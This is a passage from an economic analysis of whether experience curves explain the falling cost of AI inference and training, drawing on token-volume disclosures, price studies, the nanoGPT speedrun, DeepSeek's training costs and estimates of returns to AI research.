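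The hardware figure holds up better. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing performance that a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Using that number would lower the algorithmic share only from 3.2 to 3.1. But price-performance barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chip makers also have experience curves, so the price of a token already reflects some learning-by-doing. That learning took place in chip factories, however, where experience is measured in chips made.

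*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* attributes none of the cost reduction to hardware and about 104% to a productivity residual, which contains everything the calculation doesn't measure. If the calculation starts from prices, the residual includes thinner margins, and the paper also presents good evidence that margins shrank. OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34% in three years. When OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek entered with a rival, R1, at $0.55, and a gap that large is unlikely to reflect costs alone.

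The paper also dates a shift to faster, competition-driven price cuts to May 2024, when GPT-4o cut the price of GPT-4-level performance from $30 to $5 and DeepSeek offered its V2 model at $0.14. This explanation is plausible, but the statistical support is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.005 suggests, because testing every possible date and keeping the one with the strongest break makes a chance result more likely.

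### How providers make tokens cheaper

Providers have several ways to lower the cost of a token, and few of them depend on having served tokens before.

Batching means handling many requests at once. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and with a single request this takes far longer than the arithmetic. With 48 requests, the chip can use each reading 48 times, so the cost per token falls until the arithmetic or the memory needed to keep track of the conversations becomes the limit. This saving is an economy of scale because it depends on current traffic.

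Smaller models need less computation per token. Developers can make a good small model through distillation, in which they have a large model write out answers and reasoning, then train the small one to imitate them. A mixture-of-experts model also reduces computation, by using only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, which cuts the computation per token 18-fold. Both techniques came from deliberate research. Distillation learns from production in the sense that it uses a model's output, but a developer can generate that output for training without having any customers.

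A developer can also train a small model for longer. The venture capital firm a16z counted this among the main reasons for falling prices in 2024. In the scaling law from the first section, the two error terms A/M^0.34 and B/D^0.34 are equal at the best split between parameters M and data D. Halving M raises the first term by 27%, so keeping the error the same means shrinking the second by 27%, which takes about 2.5 times as much data. Training computation is proportional to M·D, so it rises by 24%, but each token served needs half as much computation.

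By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of data, and inference takes two for each token served. The extra training therefore reduces total computation once the model has served about 1.4 times as many tokens as the original training data contained. High volume lowers running costs here because the developer expects it and does the extra training in advance, so the model is cheap to run from its first day.

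Finally, serving software has improved. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Developers can also train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between two versions of its Claude Sonnet model. Much of the serving software comes from published research, so it spreads quickly between companies.

Companies probably do learn from running these systems day to day. Engineers can see which requests arrive together, where chips sit idle and which long prompts recur, and adjust the software accordingly. The published decompositions don't separate this learning from the rest of algorithmic efficiency. Google makes the most direct claim of learning from use. The tools used by its own developers went from half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 to more than three trillion in May, and Pichai credited the resulting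 "powerful feedback loop" with helping to improve the Gemini 3.5 model. However, this claim concerns the model's quality and includes no cost figure.

### How many tokens providers have served

An experience curve requires data on cumulative volume, but companies disclose only snapshots. According to Pichai, Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month across all its products in May 2024, about 480 trillion a year later, and more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* reports 980 trillion in June 2025 and 1.3 quadrillion that autumn.

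If volume grew exponentially between these dates, and grew before May 2024 at the same pace as in the following year, Google would have processed about 1.5 quadrillion tokens by May 2025 and about 21 quadrillion by May 2026. This cumulative total grew roughly 14-fold in that year, while monthly volume grew only about 7-fold, because Google had processed so few tokens before 2025.

Sales to outside developers have grown more slowly and more evenly. Developers' software sends requests to the models through an interface called an API. Google's API traffic rose from 7 billion tokens a minute in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) to 10 billion in Google's *Q4 earnings call*, 16 billion in Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) and 22 billion in Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). By October 2026 it had reached nearly 32 billion, about 4.5 times the figure a year earlier, according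 to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). OpenAI's API traffic grew at the same average pace, 20-fold over two years, to 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption*. If traffic grows at a steady rate for long enough, the cumulative total grows at that rate too.

### The implied learning rate

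With a yearly fall in price and a yearly growth in cumulative volume, the exponent of the experience curve is

b = ln(factor by which price fell) / ln(factor by which cumulative volume grew)

If the price falls 7-fold while cumulative volume grows 14-fold, b is 1.95/2.64, or 0.74. The learning rate, 1 − 2^(−b), is then 40%. The table shows the same calculation for other combinations. The 4.5-fold row assumes that cumulative API volume has grown as fast as current traffic, the 10-fold row is purely an assumption, and the 14-fold row uses the estimate for all Google products.

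| Yearly growth in cumulative tokens | Price falls 5-fold | Price falls 7-fold | Price falls 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 52% | 59% | 65% |
| 10-fold | 38% | 44% | 50% |
| 14-fold | 34% | 40% | 45% |

All of these are well above the 20% that Wright found for aircraft. At 20%, a 7-fold fall in price would require cumulative volume to grow about 420-fold in a year. Growing 14-fold would lower the price only 2.3-fold.

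The learning rates are considerably lower if we count only the part of the price fall that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithmic efficiency. That part, a 3-fold fall per year, gives a learning rate of 25% with Google's total volume and 40% with API volume. The 25% is close to the figures for aircraft and memory chips, but the similarity means little because it depends on choosing one company's token count over another measure, and because the 3-fold fall includes the effects of all the deliberate research of the period.

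A learning rate is the percentage fall in price each time cumulative volume doubles, which is easy to confuse with the yearly fall. If the price falls 7-fold in a year while cumulative volume grows 14-fold, the yearly fall is 86%, but volume doubles 3.8 times, so the learning rate is 40%. If growth then slowed and cumulative volume only doubled the next year, the experience curve would predict a 40% price cut, but someone who mistook the yearly fall for the learning rate would predict 86%.

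Using list prices as costs leads to errors of a similar size. For AIME, the price fell 11.7-fold a year among all models but 4.7-fold among open-weight ones, where margins were probably thin throughout. With 14-fold growth in volume, these declines give learning rates of 48% and 33%. Providers cutting their profit margins may explain the entire gap.

List prices can also hide a fall in cost. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case of a developer changing a closed model's price after launch. A closed model may serve trillions of tokens at the same price while better software lowers the cost of each one. The provider keeps the saving until a competitor or a new model forces the price down, so a price record shows sudden drops at dates that have little to do with experience.

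Tokens are also a doubtful measure of experience. The Decoder objects that Google's total mostly reflects computing effort rather than use. The total doubled between May and June 2025, but customers probably didn't get twice as much useful work out of the models within weeks. If price is measured per answer, experience should be measured in answers too. If cumulative tokens grew 14-fold but the average answer came to use twice as many tokens, cumulative answers grew roughly 7-fold. A 7-fold fall in price would then imply a learning rate of 50% instead of 40%.

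The price and volume figures also do not cover the same producers. The price estimates cover the cheapest models from dozens of companies, mostly in 2024 and 2025, while the volumes come from Google and OpenAI and run into 2026. The industry's total volume would match the prices better.

### Experience, time and new models

Even exact volumes would not show whether experience caused prices to fall, because the two problems from manufacturing apply here too. Google's API traffic rose by roughly 40% to 60% every quarter for a year, which is too steady to separate the effect of experience from that of time, and lower prices also increase use. Gundlach and colleagues and Epoch AI's 2025 study both estimated how prices changed over time, without including volume.

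A change in how fast volume grows could help separate the explanations, as it did in the war. On the assumptions above, Google's cumulative volume grew about 50-fold in the year to May 2025 and 14-fold in the year after. An experience curve with b at 0.74 would predict an 18-fold fall in price in the first year and a 7-fold fall in the second, while a pure time trend would predict the same fall in both. Published estimates of the yearly fall in price did drop, from Epoch AI's 50-fold or more to between 5-fold and 10-fold. But most of that change came from better estimation methods and more data, and a price war in 2024 could have produced a real slowdown even if experience had no effect.

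Prices fell by such different amounts across score bands that a single experience curve is hard to fit. Given Google's 14-fold growth, the 31-fold fall in the highest GPQA Diamond band implies a learning rate of 59%, while the 1.7-fold fall in the lowest implies 13%. If providers had mainly been learning to serve tokens, the savings should have reached weak and strong models more evenly, since both run on much of the same software and hardware.

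A defender of the experience curve could answer that each level of performance is a separate product. Cumulative volume at the highest level started from zero when a model first reached it, so it doubled very quickly at first, and Wright's formula therefore predicts a steep early fall in price. Testing this would require token counts for each level of performance, but the companies disclose only totals.

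It would also be hard to tell whose learning had lowered the price. The price of achieving a given score usually falls sharply when a provider replaces the model, often with one that another company trained. This is like Wright's aircraft factory switching to a new design, with the savings coming largely from the designers' work. A cleaner test would follow one unchanged model through its working life and record the provider's cost per token each month, with batch size and hardware held constant. Any remaining fall in cost would come from better ways of running the same model, though the provider would still have to separate what its engineers learned from running it from improvements taken from outside research.

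## The cost of training a model to a given standard

Much of the fall in inference prices came from newly trained models. In three well-documented cases, the cost of training a model to a fixed standard also fell, by a factor of 2.5 to 4 a year, while the cost of training the most capable models rose at a similar pace. Learning-by-doing in Wright's sense probably explains little of this fall, because companies complete few large training runs, they change the design each time, and a newcomer has reached low costs without long experience of its own.

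### Three fixed targets

| Target | Earlier cost | Later cost | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% accuracy on ImageNet | over $1,000 (2017) | $5 (2021) | 3.8-fold |
| GPT-3's performance | $4.6 million (2020) | about $460,000 (2022) | 3.2-fold |
| GPT-2's performance | $43,000 (2019) | $73 (2026) | 2.5-fold |

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the costs for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and for GPT-3. The GPT-3 row is the least reliable of the three because its starting figure is a minimum estimate of the computing bill and its final figure is a claim by Mosaic, a company that sold training services.

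The GPT-2 row is better documented. OpenAI trained the model on 32 Google chips for a week, at about $8 per chip per hour. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy (2026) reports that a model trained with nanochat, a small public training program, beat GPT-2's average score on 22 benchmarks after about three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, which together rent for $24 an hour. In the summary that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy says the cost fell 600-fold in total. A change of training data in March 2026 helped cut the time to about two hours, and Apidog gives a later record of 1.65 hours, or about $40 at the same rent.

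Much of this saving came from the chip industry. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* breaks down an earlier part of the same record, from roughly $50,000 in 2019 to the $672 that Karpathy spent on a reproduction of GPT-2 in 2024. Cheaper hardware cut the cost about 10-fold. Karpathy's run also needed about a third as many operations, largely because OpenAI had trained on the same text many times. The remaining factor of a little over two came from running the chips more efficiently. This last figure is very uncertain, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many passes GPT-2's training made over the text, and a different guess could eliminate the efficiency gain.

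### A contest with fixed hardware

The nanoGPT speedrun compares training times on fixed hardware. Contestants use eight H100s to train a model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a set prediction error, and they publish the code behind every record. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. At $24 an hour, the cost of a run fell from $18 to 57 cents. By June 2026 the record was 77.34 seconds (1.29 minutes), according to Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026).

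The number of records is a plausible measure of experience, since each new entry adds to what the next contestant can read. If Wright's formula held, each further record would bring a smaller gain. Gains did shrink over the whole contest. The first 20 records cut the time about 15-fold, to roughly three minutes, and the next 57 only halved it. But in a separate analysis, METR (2026) found that the average percentage gain per record had stayed steady since January 2025. Under Wright's formula, it would have dropped by about three quarters over those records.

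A simpler explanation for the early burst is that contestants were catching up with published research. METR sorted the records by where each idea came from, and only one of the first 20 used an idea invented in the contest. METR attributes a 6.7-fold speedup to techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries, a threefold speedup to adaptations of existing work, and a 1.6-fold speedup to ideas invented in the contest.

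The later gains also look like the result of deliberate research. METR estimates from interviews with two leading contestants that each 1% improvement takes about $2,500 of labour. That improvement saves about half a cent on a 57-cent run, so it would pay for itself only after more than 400,000 runs. People enter for the prestige or the research value, and the runs they do while competing are experiments.

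### Rising costs at the frontier

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated what developers spent on hardware and energy for the final training run of each frontier model, defined as a model among the ten that had used the most computation when it was released. This cost has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The most expensive run of 2017, for the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, cost about $600,000, and the run for GPT-4 cost about $40 million. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. This is consistent with its estimates that the computation used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year, while the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold.

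The $40 million for GPT-4 is well below the estimate of more than $100 million in the first section. Cottier and colleagues counted only the wear on the chips during the training run, not the roughly $800 million it would have cost to buy the hardware. They also left out experiments and salaries. When they studied the full development of four models, they estimated that experiments, failed attempts and later adjustments raised total computation to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost. If GPT-4's full development used twice the computation of its final run and staff made up 40% of the total cost, the model cost about $133 million.

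Pilz and colleagues explain how the cost of reaching a fixed standard can fall while frontier spending rises. Better chips and algorithms let a developer reach the same standard for less money, which they call the access effect, or a higher standard for the same money, which they call the performance effect. Suppose the cost of reaching any given standard falls 2.5-fold a year, and the leading company raises its budget 3.5-fold a year, starting from $10 million. After two years, training a model to the original standard costs $1.6 million, while the leader is spending $122 million on a model that would have cost $766 million at the start.

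Leading developers keep raising their training budgets because a better model is still worth more to them. Pilz and colleagues point out that budgets stop rising on tasks where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so there is little reason to spend more on training a better one.

### ARK Invest's forecasts

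ARK Invest, an investment firm with technology holdings, has made the best-known attempt to apply Wright's law to AI. Fortune (2023) reports that much of the firm's annual *Big Ideas* research relies on the law. ARK has published forecasts for training costs and for chips, but only the chip forecast has cumulative output on its horizontal axis.

The training forecasts extrapolate from a yearly trend. ARK Invest's *The Cost of AI Training is Improving at 50x the Speed of Moore's Law* (2020) put the cost of training ResNet-50, an image recognition network, at about $1,000 in 2017 and $10 in 2019, and predicted $1 by the end of 2020. Pilz and colleagues put the cost of a similar task at $5 in 2021. The two estimates may differ in their details, but the cost seems to have only halved between 2019 and 2021, after falling 10-fold a year over the previous two years.

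ARK Invest's *Big Ideas Monday Mini* (2023) forecast that the cost of GPT-3-level training would keep falling by 70% a year through 2030. At that rate, the cost would fall from $450,000 in 2022 to about $30 in 2030. At the 60% a year of the GPT-2 record, it would fall to about $300. ForkLog's *ARK Invest sees AI‑infrastructure outlays hitting $1.5trn by 2030* gives another ARK estimate of 75% a year. These predictions can't test Wright's law even if they come true, because a fixed yearly rate doesn't depend on how many models companies train.

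In *Applying Wright's Law To AI Accelerators*, Downing (2022) measured the output of five Nvidia chips from 2014 to 2022 in units of the oldest chip's performance, and estimated that the cost of a unit fell by 37.5% each time the cumulative number of units doubled. A unit cost about $11,000 in 2014 and $59 in 2022, and Downing predicted that it would cost 5 cents in 2030.

That prediction combines a learning rate with a forecast of production. If the cost falls 37.5% with each doubling of cumulative output, getting from $59 to 5 cents takes about 15 doublings, so output would have to grow roughly 34,000-fold in eight years. By the same formula, it grew about 2,400-fold in the previous eight.

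Measuring output in units of performance also exaggerates the effect of production. If Nvidia makes the same number of chips in every generation, and each new chip is four times as powerful at the same price, the cost per unit of performance falls fourfold. Cumulative output in those units also grows about fourfold, because each chip counts for more. The plot then gives a learning rate of about 50%, although Nvidia is making no more chips than before. Some of the measured gain in performance also came from switching from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, a saving that chip makers can't repeat for long.

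So far, costs have fallen more slowly than ARK's curve predicts. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If cumulative output has grown at least that fast, a 37.5% learning rate should have cut costs by at least 46% a year. Epoch AI's estimate of performance per dollar since 2023 corresponds to a fall of 33% a year. At that rate, a unit would cost about $2.40 in 2030. The comparison isn't exact, because ARK includes electricity and other running costs. Together, 2.5-fold growth and a 33% fall in costs imply a learning rate of about 26%, much closer to the 20% to 22% that economists have found for chip factories.

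### What a developer repeats

Boeing built thousands of nearly identical B-17s, whereas developers of frontier models changed the size, data or architecture from one model to the next. Cottier and colleagues identified 45 frontier models from all developers in the eight years to the end of 2023. If each model counts as one unit, cumulative output doubled about five and a half times. At a learning rate of 20% per doubling, this would have cut costs by 71% over the period, but the cost of reaching GPT-2's performance fell by 99.8% in seven years.

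Operating the computers is more repetitive. A large run lasts weeks or months, during which chips repeatedly fail, network links drop and the software hangs. Engineers then have to restart the run from its last saved state. Published training reports contain some evidence that they have improved at this.

When Meta trained its OPT-175B model on 992 chips in 2021 and 2022, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta used up to 16,384 chips and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them from hardware faults. Software handled nearly all of them, and only three required significant work by engineers. Manual interventions per chip per day fell by a factor of more than 100, though they may have been counted differently in the two reports. Google reported in 2023 that its largest run spent 97% of its time on useful work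 with Gemini, up from 85% before.

Chip utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into training the model, has improved less steadily. Google's 2022 report on its PaLM model put utilisation at 21% for GPT-3 and 46% for PaLM. Two years later Meta reached only 38% to 43% with Llama 3, partly because it is harder to keep more chips busy at once.

Higher utilisation and a larger share of useful time are the best candidates for learning-by-doing in training, but they can't lower costs very far. Raising utilisation from 21% to 46% and useful time from 85% to 97% would together cut the cost of a run 2.5-fold, and utilisation can never exceed 100%. This saving is about the size of the factor that Gundlach could not attribute to cheaper hardware or fewer operations in GPT-2's record. Some of the improvement also came from software that engineers wrote before the run began.

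A run on 16,000 chips would hardly be practical if every fault needed an engineer. Experience in handling failures may therefore matter more for making large models possible, a benefit that a cost curve doesn't show, than for making a given model cheaper.

### Spreading the cost of training

If training costs a fixed amount F, running the model costs v per token and users have consumed X tokens, the average cost per token is

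F/X + v

Suppose training costs $40 million and inference costs 50 cents per million tokens. After 1 trillion tokens the average cost is $40.50 per million, and after 2 trillion it is $20.50, a fall of 49%. Between 80 trillion and 160 trillion, it falls from $1.00 to 75 cents, or 25%. At 8 quadrillion tokens, another doubling lowers it by about half a percent. In general, the percentage fall from doubling the volume is half of training's share of the average cost before the doubling.

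An analyst could easily mistake the early part of this curve for very fast learning, although neither the model nor the software has changed. Controlling for current output wouldn't remove the effect, because the average cost depends on all the tokens the model has ever served. The analyst can avoid this mistake by excluding training costs and tracking the cost of serving one more token, which stays at 50 cents throughout.

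A larger market can also justify a more expensive model that is cheaper to run. Epoch AI has a simple model of this, in which output is proportional to

I·T^c

where T is the computation spent on training, I is the computation spent on inference, and c measures how well one substitutes for the other. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. In that case, doubling both kinds of computation produces four times the output, so each unit of output needs half as much computation. Output has doubled twice while its cost has halved, which is a fall of 29% per doubling. If output grows steadily, a plot against cumulative output will show the same 29%, even though nobody has learned anything and the whole saving is an economy of scale. The substitution works only within limits, usually a few factors of ten, so the saving can't continue indefinitely.

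### DeepSeek as a late entrant

If a company's own experience determined its costs, a newcomer should pay more than established rivals to train a model of the same quality. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, and its V3 model, released in December 2024, is a test case. DeepSeek reported that the final training run took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which it priced at $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. Meta used 30.84 million hours, on slightly better chips, to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months before V3. DeepSeek reported that V3 matched or beat that model on most benchmarks.

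The $5.576 million is the cost of one training run at an assumed rental price for the GPUs. It excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek stated, earlier research and experiments on the design, algorithms and data. Cottier and colleagues' ranges for other developers would put the full cost of developing V3 at roughly $9 million to $44 million. DeepSeek later gave a cost of $294,000 for the reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, but this covers only the additional training that turned V3 into R1.

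Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, argued in January 2025 that V3 was an expected point on an existing trend. He guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. V3 came out roughly a year after the leading American models were trained, and he judged it to be about a factor of two behind them in effective computation. It would therefore have been normal for V3 to cost about an eighth as much to train. Amodei put the cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. If it was $30 million, V3 cost a bit less than a fifth as much, which is slightly more than the trend implied.

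Amodei had an interest in this conclusion, since his essay also defended American limits on chip exports to China, but independent figures support his argument. The fixed-target costs at the start of this section fell by a factor of 2.5 to 3.8 a year. Doubling those factors to account for the gap in quality gives an expected saving of 5-fold to 7.6-fold, close to what DeepSeek achieved.

DeepSeek's training costs were therefore about what a company with a longer record would have paid at the same date. This is evidence against a company's own experience being the main cause of falling costs. It doesn't show whether the cause was the passage of time, the industry's combined experience or published research, because all three had advanced by then.

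DeepSeek also had earlier experience. It had already trained a 67-billion-parameter model and V2, and Amodei cited reports that it owned 50,000 advanced chips worth about $1 billion. Its published figures allow a rare comparison of one company's successive runs. Training on a trillion tokens took 300,600 chip-hours for the 67-billion model, 172,800 for V2 and 180,000 for V3. V2 and V3 are mixture-of-experts models that use only 21 billion and 37 billion parameters per token. The arithmetic completed per chip-hour therefore fell by almost half when DeepSeek changed to the new design, then rose by about 70% with V3. Some of the recovery came from 8-bit arithmetic, but the initial fall suggests that a new design makes part of a developer's earlier experience useless. The change still reduced the chip-hours needed per token, because V2 required so much less arithmetic.

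### How knowledge reaches competitors

DeepSeek could learn from other companies' work. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind almost all language models, and early mixture-of-experts language models. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models, which would be a direct spillover. DeepSeek later said it had not done so deliberately, though its web data contained text written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek in turn published V3's parameters and a detailed account of its methods.

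Public projects suggest that a newcomer may need little production experience. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three students set a speedrun record of 81.2 seconds as part of a Yale course, starting from code that contained the results of about 80 earlier records. Karpathy took most of nanochat's improvements from the same code. Knowledge also passes from small projects to large ones. METR notes that the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 used Muon, a method for adjusting a network's parameters that a contestant invented for the speedrun.

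Nobody has the training-run records needed to estimate how much more a developer learns from its own work than from a rival's. The cases here suggest that the ratio is lower than the three-to-one ratio for memory chips, at least for methods that can be shared in a paper or a code repository.

Knowledge about very large runs probably spreads more slowly. Karpathy found that some speedrun techniques failed in nanochat, and that settings tuned on small models didn't carry over to bigger ones. A company that trains at the largest scale can therefore learn things that nobody else can afford to check, and it has good reason to keep them secret. Amodei put V3's performance close to that of American models seven to ten months older. That lead is valuable in a fast-moving market, but if costs depended on each company's own accumulated production, a rival would be expected to need longer to catch up.

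## Algorithmic efficiency against cumulative research effort

The closest thing AI has to a fitted experience curve relates the computation needed for a given level of performance to the research done so far. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives an estimate implying that this computation falls by 52% each time cumulative research effort doubles, with a 95% interval from 27% to 83%. The curve has the same mathematical form as Wright's, but it measures experience by paid research rather than production. Most estimates of the curve come from dividing one growth rate by another, which can't show that the research caused the improvement.

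### From research effort to a power law

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces economic growth. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, or one divided by the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. R is the research effort at a given moment, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

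The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage growth that the same research effort produces. Tadepalli mentions two easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

Multiplying both sides of the equation by A^(β−1) puts everything that involves A on the left, where it equals the rate of change of A^β/β. Integrating from time 0 to time T then gives

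A(T)^β = A(0)^β + β·δ·∫R^λ dt

If λ is 1, the integral is simply the total research effort between the two dates, so A^β rises in a straight line with cumulative research. Once cumulative research, S, is large enough to make the starting value unimportant, the computation C needed for a fixed level of performance follows

C(S) = C1·S^(−1/β)

This is Wright's formula with research in place of output and 1/β in place of b.

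If λ isn't 1, the integral adds up R^λ instead of R, and the result is a power law in cumulative research only under certain conditions. The simplest is that research effort grows by a steady percentage each year. Cumulative research then grows at the same rate, and the exponent becomes

r = λ/β

Economists define the returns to research, r, as the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research effort quadruples efficiency. The learning rate is therefore 1 − 2^(−r).

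Even when r is above 1, returns diminish, because each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the one before. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this by counting research in papers. If the first doubling takes 2 papers, the second 6 and the third 18, the requirement triples each time and r is 0.63. If the requirement instead grows by half each time, so that the second doubling takes 3 papers, r is 1.7. The value r = 1 gets a lot of attention because progress would speed up above it and slow down below it if AI systems did all the research and their output rose in step with efficiency.

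### How fast efficiency improves

Any estimate of r needs a figure for how quickly efficiency has improved. The best-known figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, who studied 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore rose about 2.7-fold a year, which later work usually rounds to 3-fold.

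In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho examined the evidence, including newer estimates by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, by Scher, and by Ho and different co-authors. Most of the newer estimates are higher.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho and others, 2025, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) |
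| Scher, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The interval for the 2024 paper is much wider than the original one because it comes from a recalculation with newer data.

A shortage of data explains much of the disagreement. To measure progress, researchers need each model's training computation, performance and release date. Developers often keep the training computation secret, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so few of them can track a long trend.

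One common way to estimate gains in algorithmic efficiency is to pick a level of performance, find models that reached it with progressively less computation, and fit a line to them. With only a few models per line, the slope can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold gain every month would compound to more than 200 million-fold in a year.

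The alternative is to fit a single statistical model to all the data, which makes the result depend on the model's assumptions. In one paper, Ho assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill objected that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

The studies also cover different stages of training. The 2024 paper covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ho's 10-fold guess also includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Early reasoning models improved efficiency roughly 10-fold on some science and mathematics benchmarks, but developers publish too little about post-training for anyone to estimate a trend.

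Better data also raises the measured rate. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training computation. This is a gain of more than 30-fold if the computation that went into BERT is left out. Ho thinks most of the measured progress may come from data rather than new algorithms. Some gains also grow with the size of the training run, so part of the measured progress may reflect larger budgets.

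Ho also has doubts about the 10-fold guess. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times as efficient, even though the two models have fairly similar designs. A direct comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model trained with the same amount of computation, suggests a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Efficiency has very probably improved several-fold a year, but the evidence can't support a more exact figure.

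### Chess engines

The best data on the returns to research come from chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises a 2024 study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho of Stockfish, one of the world's strongest chess programs. Stockfish's developers measure how much each improvement raises the program's Elo rating, the standard score for playing strength. Giving the program more computing time also raises its rating by a known amount. Erdil and his co-authors could therefore express each improvement as the extra computing time that would have had the same effect.

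They measured research effort by the number of tests the project had run on proposed changes. They estimated an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, for a 95% interval of roughly 0.53 to 1.12. At the estimated r, each doubling of cumulative research effort cut the computation needed for a given playing strength by about 44%.

The evidence for chess programs is much better than the evidence for language models, because both improvements and research effort were recorded in detail and varied over time. The researchers could see how progress changed when testing sped up or slowed down, instead of comparing two averages. However, a chess program is a narrow product, and its developers have a precise measure of success that language model developers lack.

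### Computer vision and language models

For other kinds of software, Erdil and his co-authors had only an average rate of improvement over several years and a count of the researchers who had published in the field. They started with a wide range of plausible values for r and used Bayesian statistics to narrow it. The data amount to a single point, so nobody can check how well the equation fits. Forethought reports central estimates of 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

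These fields may give too favourable a picture, because researchers tend to measure progress where there has been some. Forethought cites a survey of many families of algorithms in which close to half had barely improved in efficiency over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled at least once a year. If software in general had shown the same returns as computer vision, so many families would probably not have stagnated unless almost nobody was working on them.

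In 2025, Ho and Parker Whitfill used the same method, measuring research effort by the number of published papers. They estimated an r of 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The table lists these results with the figures for chess and Tadepalli's estimate. The intervals are 90% for Ho and Whitfill and 95% for the other two.

| Field | Measure of research effort | r | Interval | Fall in computation per doubling of research |
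|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 44% |
| Computer vision | Published papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 58% |
| Language models | Published papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 73% |
| Mostly language models (Tadepalli) | Staff at AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 52% |

The two exponents behind Ho and Whitfill's results are less believable than their ratio. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages them over three fields and gets 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, doubling their number should make progress less than twice as fast, so Tadepalli's model rules out λ above 1.

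With these averages, r is about 1.4 as long as research effort keeps growing at a steady rate. If research effort levelled off, efficiency would grow with cumulative research to the power 1/β, which is 0.99. A forecaster who kept using 1.4 would overestimate the efficiency gain from each further doubling of cumulative research.

### Tadepalli's ratio

Tadepalli's estimate is the easiest to check because it needs only two numbers. Dividing the law of motion by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, δ·R^λ·A^(−β). If this rate has been constant, then the growth of R^λ must have exactly offset the growth of A^β, so λ·g_R = β·g_A, where g_R and g_A are the growth rates of research effort and efficiency. It follows that

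r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

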